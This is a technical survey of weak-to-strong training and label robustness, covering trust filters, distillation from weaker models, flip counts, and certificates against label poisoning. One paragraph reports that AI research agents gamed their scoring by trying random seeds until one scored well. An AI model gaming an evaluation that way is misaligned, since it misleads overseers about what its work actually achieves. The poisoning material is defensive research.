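A weak model's internal activity seems to be a better signal of whether its answer is right than its stated confidence. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is right from the model's last hidden state after answering. For the general-knowledge tests, the network learned from MMLU and then judged answers on five other benchmarks without further training. The student trained on the labels the network trusted most. Comparison students trained on the same number of labels, which were either weak labels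 chosen without regard to trust or correct labels.

| Student, with its teacher | No training | Weak labels, unfiltered | Weak labels, most trusted | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B from OLMo2-1B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B from Qwen3-0.6B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B from Qwen3-1.7B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
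| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B from OLMo2-1B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B from Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

In the last row, a teacher that solved 6.9% of the test puzzles produced a better student than correct labels did. This is partly because some "wrong" moves were good moves that the dataset did not list. But when Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced those moves, about 5% of the labels, with the official ones, accuracy fell only from 44.1% to 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from which puzzles the filter kept. The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but a random choice of equally easy ones did not help the largest students, so difficulty does not fully explain the advantage. The result also does not always hold. In the OLMo2 row, the same filter left the student 13 points short of one trained on correct labels.

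The filter needs labelled data from a similar task, and it worked poorly when the type of task changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. Choosing the cut-off takes checked labels from the new task too. Uzunoğlu and colleagues keep all labels above a threshold if the error rate r measured on n checked ones satisfies

r + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable error rate and δ the accepted risk of being wrong. For α = 10% and δ = 5%, even a flawless sample has to contain 150 checked labels above the threshold. In their own test with α = 10%, the rule kept 16% of the pool. Someone with two dozen labels can use such a filter but cannot certify it.

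A third approach combines the student's prediction with the teacher's label. Suppose the student gives class A a probability of 80% and the teacher's label is B. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on items like this one, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the odds for A are 0.8 × 0.3 to 0.2 × 0.7, which is a probability of 63%. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the probability of A drops to 31%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes one method that estimates the teacher's reliability for each item from features such as its confidence and its agreement with the student, computes these probabilities, trains the student on them and repeats. The method recovered 78% of the gap in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

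AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 devised that method. In five days, nine of them found an approach that recovered 97%, whereas two of the researchers had reached 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues caught them exploiting this by trying random seeds until one scored well. Of two methods tested on new data, one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues applied the method that combines opinions to a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The base model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels.

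### Can weak labels ever be enough?

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, argue that under some conditions refinement methods fall short of the target model no matter how much data they use. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, such as careful and careless. The target model mixes the same ways of answering in different proportions. The weak model has been adapted to the task, but it gives worse answers within each way of answering.

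Training the strong model on weak answers then teaches it the weak model's flaws, and keeping some of the original data combines those flaws with the wrong proportions of ways of answering. A popular alternative is to show the strong model several weak answers and have it write better ones. This only partly works because the examples rarely rule out every unwanted way of answering, so the new labels still reflect some of them. Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that would reach the target by solving for the proportions directly, but they call it impractical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

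The conclusion depends on that picture of a pretrained model, and theories with other assumptions favour plain training on weak labels. Experiments on whole answers have had mixed results. Somerstep and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a strong model learned to match the word probabilities of a small model that was expert in mathematics. The strong model's score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.9% to 54.4%, above the small model's 51.8%. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 26.3% to 25.9%, close to the small model's 26.0%. That drop is too small to prove anything, though a variant of the method designed for weaker teachers avoided it and reached 27.0%.

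*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) gives a reason to expect such slips. A student that matches its teacher's word probabilities perfectly performs exactly as the teacher does, so it can keep an advantage only if the match is incomplete. The paper instead proposes using the change in the small model during its own training to decide which of the strong model's updates to strengthen. The strong model then follows the direction of that improvement without being trained to reproduce the small model's answers.

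## How few labels must change to reverse a prediction, and can a limit be proved?

Injection tests change labels at random and report the average loss of accuracy. That average may not show how fragile a single prediction is, because changing a few well-chosen labels can do far more damage than changing the same number at random. The flip count of a prediction is the smallest number of training labels that must change to reverse it.

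For ridge regression with two classes, the flip count is easy to compute by hand. The score is a weighted sum of the labels, so changing a label lowers the score by twice that label's contribution. Suppose ten labels contribute 0.30, 0.25, 0.12, 0.09, 0.09, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, −0.05 and −0.10 to a score of 0.80 for the predicted class. Changing the first label lowers the score to 0.20, and changing the second as well lowers it to −0.30, so the flip count is 2. Only two of the 45 possible pairs reverse the prediction, so two random errors would reverse it about 4% of the time, and the query would look safe in an injection test.

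Taking the largest contributions first gives the exact flip count whenever the weights do not depend on the labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows this for ridge regression with any measure of similarity between items, and for support vector machines with a penalty so heavy that every example gets the same weight whatever the labels are. Such a support vector machine is the averaging rule described earlier.

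With more than two classes, the minimum number of label changes needed to produce one particular wrong class is hard to compute. The minimum needed to produce any wrong class is easier to compute, because it is enough to compare the predicted class with each rival separately. If the changes that move a rival past the predicted class put a third class on top, then reaching that third class took no more changes than reaching the rival would.

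A stronger ridge penalty λ usually spreads the weight over more labels, so more labels must change to reverse a prediction, but it may reduce accuracy. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) measured the share of queries whose predictions cannot change at a given level of label error, and found that λ controls the trade-off between this robustness and accuracy in linear models.

### Estimating the effect of a label without retraining

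In most classifiers the weights shift when a label changes, so simple addition no longer gives an exact answer. An influence function estimates the effect of a change in the training data without retraining. At the end of training, the slope of the loss is zero. Changing one label tilts the loss, and its minimum moves by roughly the new slope divided by the curvature, in the downhill direction:

Δw ≈ −(1/N) · H^(−1) · (g_i′ − g_i).

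Here Δw is the change in the parameters, N the number of training examples and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. The gradients g_i and g_i′ are those of example i's loss with its old and new labels. For logistic regression, their difference is simply −x_i if the label changes from 0 to 1, and x_i if it changes from 1 to 0. The probability p that the model gives a query x therefore changes by about

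± p(1 − p) · x′H^(−1)x_i / N,

which closely resembles the ridge weights.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, built a search for small sets of labels on this estimate. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign.) It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the labels as they are and note the query's predicted probability.
2. For every training example, estimate how much that probability would change if the example's label were the other one.
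3. Sort the examples so that those pushing hardest towards the opposite prediction come first.
4. Add up the estimates in that order until the total carries the probability across the decision threshold, usually 50%. The examples added so far form the candidate set. If the list runs out first, the search has failed.
5. Change the labels in the candidate set, retrain, and check whether the prediction reverses.

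After the training in step 1, the search took an average of 0.02 to 0.3 seconds per query on a laptop processor, depending on the dataset and features. The table shows how often the search worked for logistic regression, with texts represented by word counts.

| Dataset | Training examples | Queries with a candidate set | Queries reversed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 61% | 49% |
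| Film reviews | 6,920 | 100% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 99% | 87% |
| Tweet sentiment | 18,000 | 100% | 75% |

The results were similar with BERT features. When the search found a set, retraining confirmed the reversal in 51% to 88% of cases. A confirmed set proves that the flip count is at most the size of that set, but a smaller set may exist.

Step 4 wrongly treats the probability as linear in the score. At a probability of 99%, the factor p(1 − p) is so small that the search requires a score shift about eleven times larger than necessary. This may be one reason the search found no set for 39% of the loan queries.

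### What flip counts revealed

Yang and colleagues found that relabelling less than 2% of the training examples reversed the prediction for many queries. Their summary overstates this by saying it is always so. On film reviews, the sets of labels their search found averaged 139, or 2.0% of the data, and for some queries on other datasets it found no set that reversed the prediction. The averages were much lower on loans (67 labels, 0.3%) and hate speech (49 labels, 0.5%). These percentages don't carry over to a support set of 25 labels, where 2% is half a label.

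Some confident predictions had small flip counts, most clearly on hate speech. This can happen when a high score comes from a few large contributions. On some other datasets, flip count and confidence were closely correlated, so the flip count added little information beyond confidence.

As the share of flipped training labels rose from zero to 30%, the average flip count fell clearly while accuracy barely changed. This is plausible because an error rate of η multiplies the typical score by 1 − 2η. At 30% errors, the score shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its sign, so the prediction stays the same but takes fewer further label changes to reverse. Beyond 50% errors, flip counts rose again as the models became more confident in the inverted labels.

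Changing labels reverses a prediction with far fewer examples than deleting examples does. On correctly labelled data, the better of two deletion methods needed an average of 440 examples for loans, 637 for film reviews and 412 for hate speech, five to eight times as many as changing labels. Deleting an example only removes its support for the prediction, while changing its label also adds support for the opposite one. The contributions of the deleted examples must therefore add up to twice as much, which means including examples that contribute less.

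A candidate set is not a reliable list of wrong labels. With 30% of the training labels flipped, Yang and colleagues searched for sets of labels that, if changed, would reverse wrong predictions. On hate speech, about 56 of the 64 labels in an average set were wrong. The figures were 12 of 35 on loans and 0.8 of 2.1 on film reviews, not much better than the 30% expected from random picking.

Combining influence over many wrong predictions seems to work better for finding wrong labels. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) scored each training example by its average influence on all the test items a model misclassified. In one experiment with deliberately flipped labels, a threshold on this score caught almost 90% of the flipped labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. The method needs a test set with trustworthy labels.

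### Exact search in a small support set

Yang and colleagues designed their search for two classes, thousands of examples and a convex loss, meaning a loss with a single lowest point. A fine-tuned network's loss is not convex, and the search's estimate is less accurate with a small support set because each label accounts for a large share of the training loss. But with a small support set, the user doesn't need an estimate and can instead try every possible change, retraining each time.

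In a 5-way 5-shot task, each of the 25 labels has four alternatives. That gives 100 ways to change one label, 4,800 ways to change two and 147,200 ways to change three. If a linear probe takes a tenth of a second to fit, testing all single and double changes takes about eight minutes, and testing the triple changes takes another four hours. Each retrained classifier can be scored on every query, so more queries add little time. For two classes with five examples each, there are only 175 ways to change up to three labels.

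The number of possible combinations of label changes grows quickly with the size of the task. With 70 labels in seven classes, there are 86,940 ways to change two labels and nearly 12 million ways to change three. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) consider an exhaustive search infeasible beyond one or two changes in their setting.

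When retraining a fine-tuned network with changed labels, the user should keep the random seed fixed, because otherwise a different order of training examples, rather than the changed labels, might reverse the prediction. Demonstrations in a prompt require no retraining. With eight two-class demonstrations, checking every change of one or two labels takes 36 extra runs of the model per query.

### Proving that a few bad examples cannot matter

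A search that finds a set puts an upper limit on the flip count. A certificate gives a lower limit, by proving that no change to up to a certain number of examples can alter the prediction. For few-shot classifiers, Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, designed a classifier that makes such proofs easy. It keeps the pretrained model fixed and does the following for each query:

1. Measure the distance from the query's feature vector to each labelled example's.
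2. Within each class, drop the K′ largest and the K′ smallest distances and average the rest.
3. Predict the class with the smallest average.

This is related to the medians covered earlier, but it applies to distances instead of feature vectors. The proof assumes that an attacker can replace T examples in every class with anything, while each class keeps K examples. To make the predicted class look as far away as possible, the attacker turns its T smallest distances into very large ones. If T is at most K′, those large values are dropped, and the average is taken over values T places higher in the original sorted list. For a rival class, the worst case is a shift of T places down. The prediction is safe if the predicted class still has the smaller average after both shifts.

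Take two classes, three examples of each and K′ = 1, so that only the middle distance counts.

| | Distances | Middle distance | Worst case, one change per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Rival class | 5, 6, 9 | 6 | 5 |

In the worst case, the attacker replaces the example at distance 1 with a distant one and the rival's example at distance 9 with a very close one. The comparison becomes 4 against 5, so the prediction holds. With two changes per class, the attacker controls two of the three distances and can set the middle one to any value, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

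The prediction here survives one change per class because every example of the predicted class is closer to the query than any example of the rival class. With five examples per class and K′ = 2, surviving two changes per class requires the same separation. Wang and colleagues also prove that their limit is tight, meaning that some attack with one more bad example makes the prediction wrong or tied.

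### How much accuracy the certificates guarantee

Certified accuracy at T is the share of queries where the classifier is right and T bad examples provably cannot change its prediction. FCert is an alternative to two older ways of certifying a vote. In nearest-neighbour voting, T bad examples can change at most T votes. In partition voting, the developer splits the examples into separate groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote among the classifiers. Bagging is similar but draws the groups at random, with overlaps.

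Wang and colleagues tested all of these methods on images of birds and everyday objects, using CLIP and DINOv2 features and five to 15 examples per class. FCert was about as accurate as ordinary few-shot classifiers when nothing was corrupted, and they report that it did better than the voting methods under attack. Linear probes and prototype classifiers have no proven guarantee, so they attacked these directly and measured the remaining accuracy. FCert's guaranteed accuracy under any attack was higher than the linear probe's measured accuracy under the attack they used.

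Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, give exact figures for 5-way 10-shot tasks with CLIP, where T is the total number of bad examples among the 50.

| Certified accuracy | Objects (tiered-ImageNet), T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | Birds (CUB), T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 82% | 76% | 56% | 86% | 78% | 46% |
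| Partition vote | 88% | 82% | 66% | 94% | 92% | 66% |
| FCert | 92% | 88% | 70% | 96% | 88% | 66% |
| LeFCert | 98% | 96% | 92% | 96% | 94% | 84% |

Each figure comes from only 50 queries, so one query changes it by two percentage points. FCert's lead over partition voting is therefore uncertain, and it had no lead on the bird images. At T = 5 all four methods drop to zero, because five bad examples could all fall in one class and make up half of it.

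LeFCert, Lai and colleagues' own method, extends FCert by also comparing the query with CLIP's text features for each class name. Tampering with the examples can't change these names, which probably accounts for most of the gain. But CLIP used without any examples is unaffected by corrupted examples, so its certified accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy at every T. It is the natural benchmark for LeFCert, but the three baselines in these tests don't include it.

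A certificate for one query also assumes that the attacker uses every bad example against that query. A collective certificate bounds how many predictions a single set of bad examples can reverse at once. In a separate test on tiered-ImageNet with T = 4 and 500 queries, FCert certified 49% of queries, LeFCert 71% and the collective version of LeFCert 85%. The collective figure is usually more relevant to a user, since all the queries share the same support set and its errors.

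### Label errors are easier to guard against than arbitrary corruption

All the certificates in the table cover attackers who can replace items as well as their labels. An ordinary label error changes only the label, so the certificates cover these errors too. However, they are often stricter than label errors require.

In the three-shot example, FCert can guarantee nothing against two arbitrary changes in total, because both might affect the predicted class. But if only labels can change and each class still has three examples afterward, two changes must swap one item from each class. The worst swap gives 4 against 5, so the prediction holds. Reversing it takes two swaps, or four label changes.

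The difference is much larger for classifiers without trimming. A prototype classifier has no certificate against arbitrary corruption, because one extreme example can move a class average arbitrarily far. It can have one against label changes alone, because every item's position is known. In the ten-label example at the start of this section, the flip count of 2 is a proof that no single label error can reverse the prediction.

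### Exact certificates for wide neural networks

Sabanayagam and colleagues were the first to obtain exact label-only certificates for neural networks. They used the fact that a very wide network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine whose similarity measure, the neural tangent kernel, compares how two items would change the network's parameters. To test a prediction, they solve an optimisation problem that finds the lowest score the original prediction can get under any allowed set of label changes, with the conditions that define a trained support vector machine as constraints. If that score is still positive, no allowed set of changes reverses the prediction.

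The method uses three yes-or-no variables per labelled example, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it works for at most 100 to 200 training labels. That is too few for most machine learning but enough for many few-shot tasks.

In one test, networks sorted research papers into two fields after learning from ten labelled papers per field. They could also use the citations between papers. Certified accuracy against one changed label out of 20 was 79% for the best design and 53% for another, but only 23% for a network that ignored the citations. Against four changed labels, no individual prediction could be certified. For all the citation-based designs shown, the collective certificates still guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions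 would stay the same, whichever four labels were changed.

These guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a finite network of width w, its gap to the support vector machine shrinks roughly as ln(w)/√w, so the certificate is approximate and its accuracy depends on the network.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for large datasets by using the heavily penalised support vector machine mentioned above, which only requires sorting the contributions. On CIFAR-10, with fixed pretrained features and 50,000 training images, they certified some predictions against 1,000 changed labels, whereas partition voting had certified none beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy under such a heavy penalty as competitive, while Gosch and colleagues consider it a drawback.

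### What partition voting needs

Partition voting works with any classifier, including an ordinary network, because the proof depends only on the vote counts. A changed label can affect only the group it belongs to, as long as the assignment to groups does not depend on the labels. If the leading class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is safe against about (n₁ − n₂)/2 changes, rounded down. This guarantee is strongest when all groups vote for the same class, and with k groups it can cover at most k/2 changes.

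Splitting the labels into groups and taking a vote works poorly when labels are scarce, since more groups mean fewer labels in each. Gosch and colleagues split the labels of Cora-ML, a network of research papers in seven classes, into 80 groups of about ten. The vote was about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for one network trained on all the labels. In a 5-way 5-shot task, at most five groups can have an example of every class, so the method can prove that a prediction withstands at most two label changes.

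The remedy is to let each group label more papers. The group first spreads its known labels along links to neighbouring papers, then trains a network on the enlarged set and adds that network's most confident predictions. This brought accuracy back to around 80%. The proof still holds because a group's added labels depend only on its own given labels and on data assumed to be clean. Spreading labels works only when linked items usually belong to the same class.

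Partition voting also gives a lower guarantee than it could, because the proof assumes that one changed label is enough to reverse a group's vote. Suppose that four of five groups vote for class A and one votes for class B. Two votes must change for B to win, so the usual proof covers only one changed label. But if the four A groups have flip counts of 2, 3, 3 and 4, changing two votes takes at least 2 + 3 = 5 labels, so the prediction is safe against four.

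Using such flip counts, Mohgaonkar and colleagues got a higher median guarantee on CIFAR-10 with ten groups (219 label changes) than with 1,000 (173). They also found that a single classifier trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than a vote among classifiers trained on separate groups, across several datasets and kinds of classifier. This is a reason to certify one simple classifier directly, rather than split the labels, when the support set is small.

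### What a user can conclude

The numbers in this section support different conclusions:

| Result for one prediction | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The influence method proposes a set of m labels, without retraining | These labels are worth checking, but the flip count is unknown |
| Retraining on the m changed labels reverses the prediction | The flip count is at most m |
| Trying every change of up to m labels never reverses it | The flip count is above m, for this training procedure |
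| A label-only certificate covers T changes | No T label errors can reverse it |
| FCert covers T bad examples per class | No T bad examples per class can reverse it, whether the labels or the items are wrong |

The certificates cover corrections to labels as well as corruptions, so they are useful when the given labels may already contain errors. If a prediction is certified against T label changes and at most T of the given labels are wrong, the classifier would make the same prediction with all the labels corrected, and the user does not need to know which labels are wrong.

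The binomial formula above gives the chance that the errors stay within the limit. In a 5-way 5-shot task with 10% independent errors, every class has at most two wrong labels 96% of the time. With 20% errors, this falls to 74%. A certificate for two errors in the whole support set is much weaker, since 25 labels with 10% errors contain at most two wrong ones only 54% of the time. Errors that cluster in one class make the odds worse.

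A certificate does not show whether the prediction is right. A classifier that always predicted "dog" would be certified against any number of label changes for every query, so a certified size is of little use without the classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled queries.
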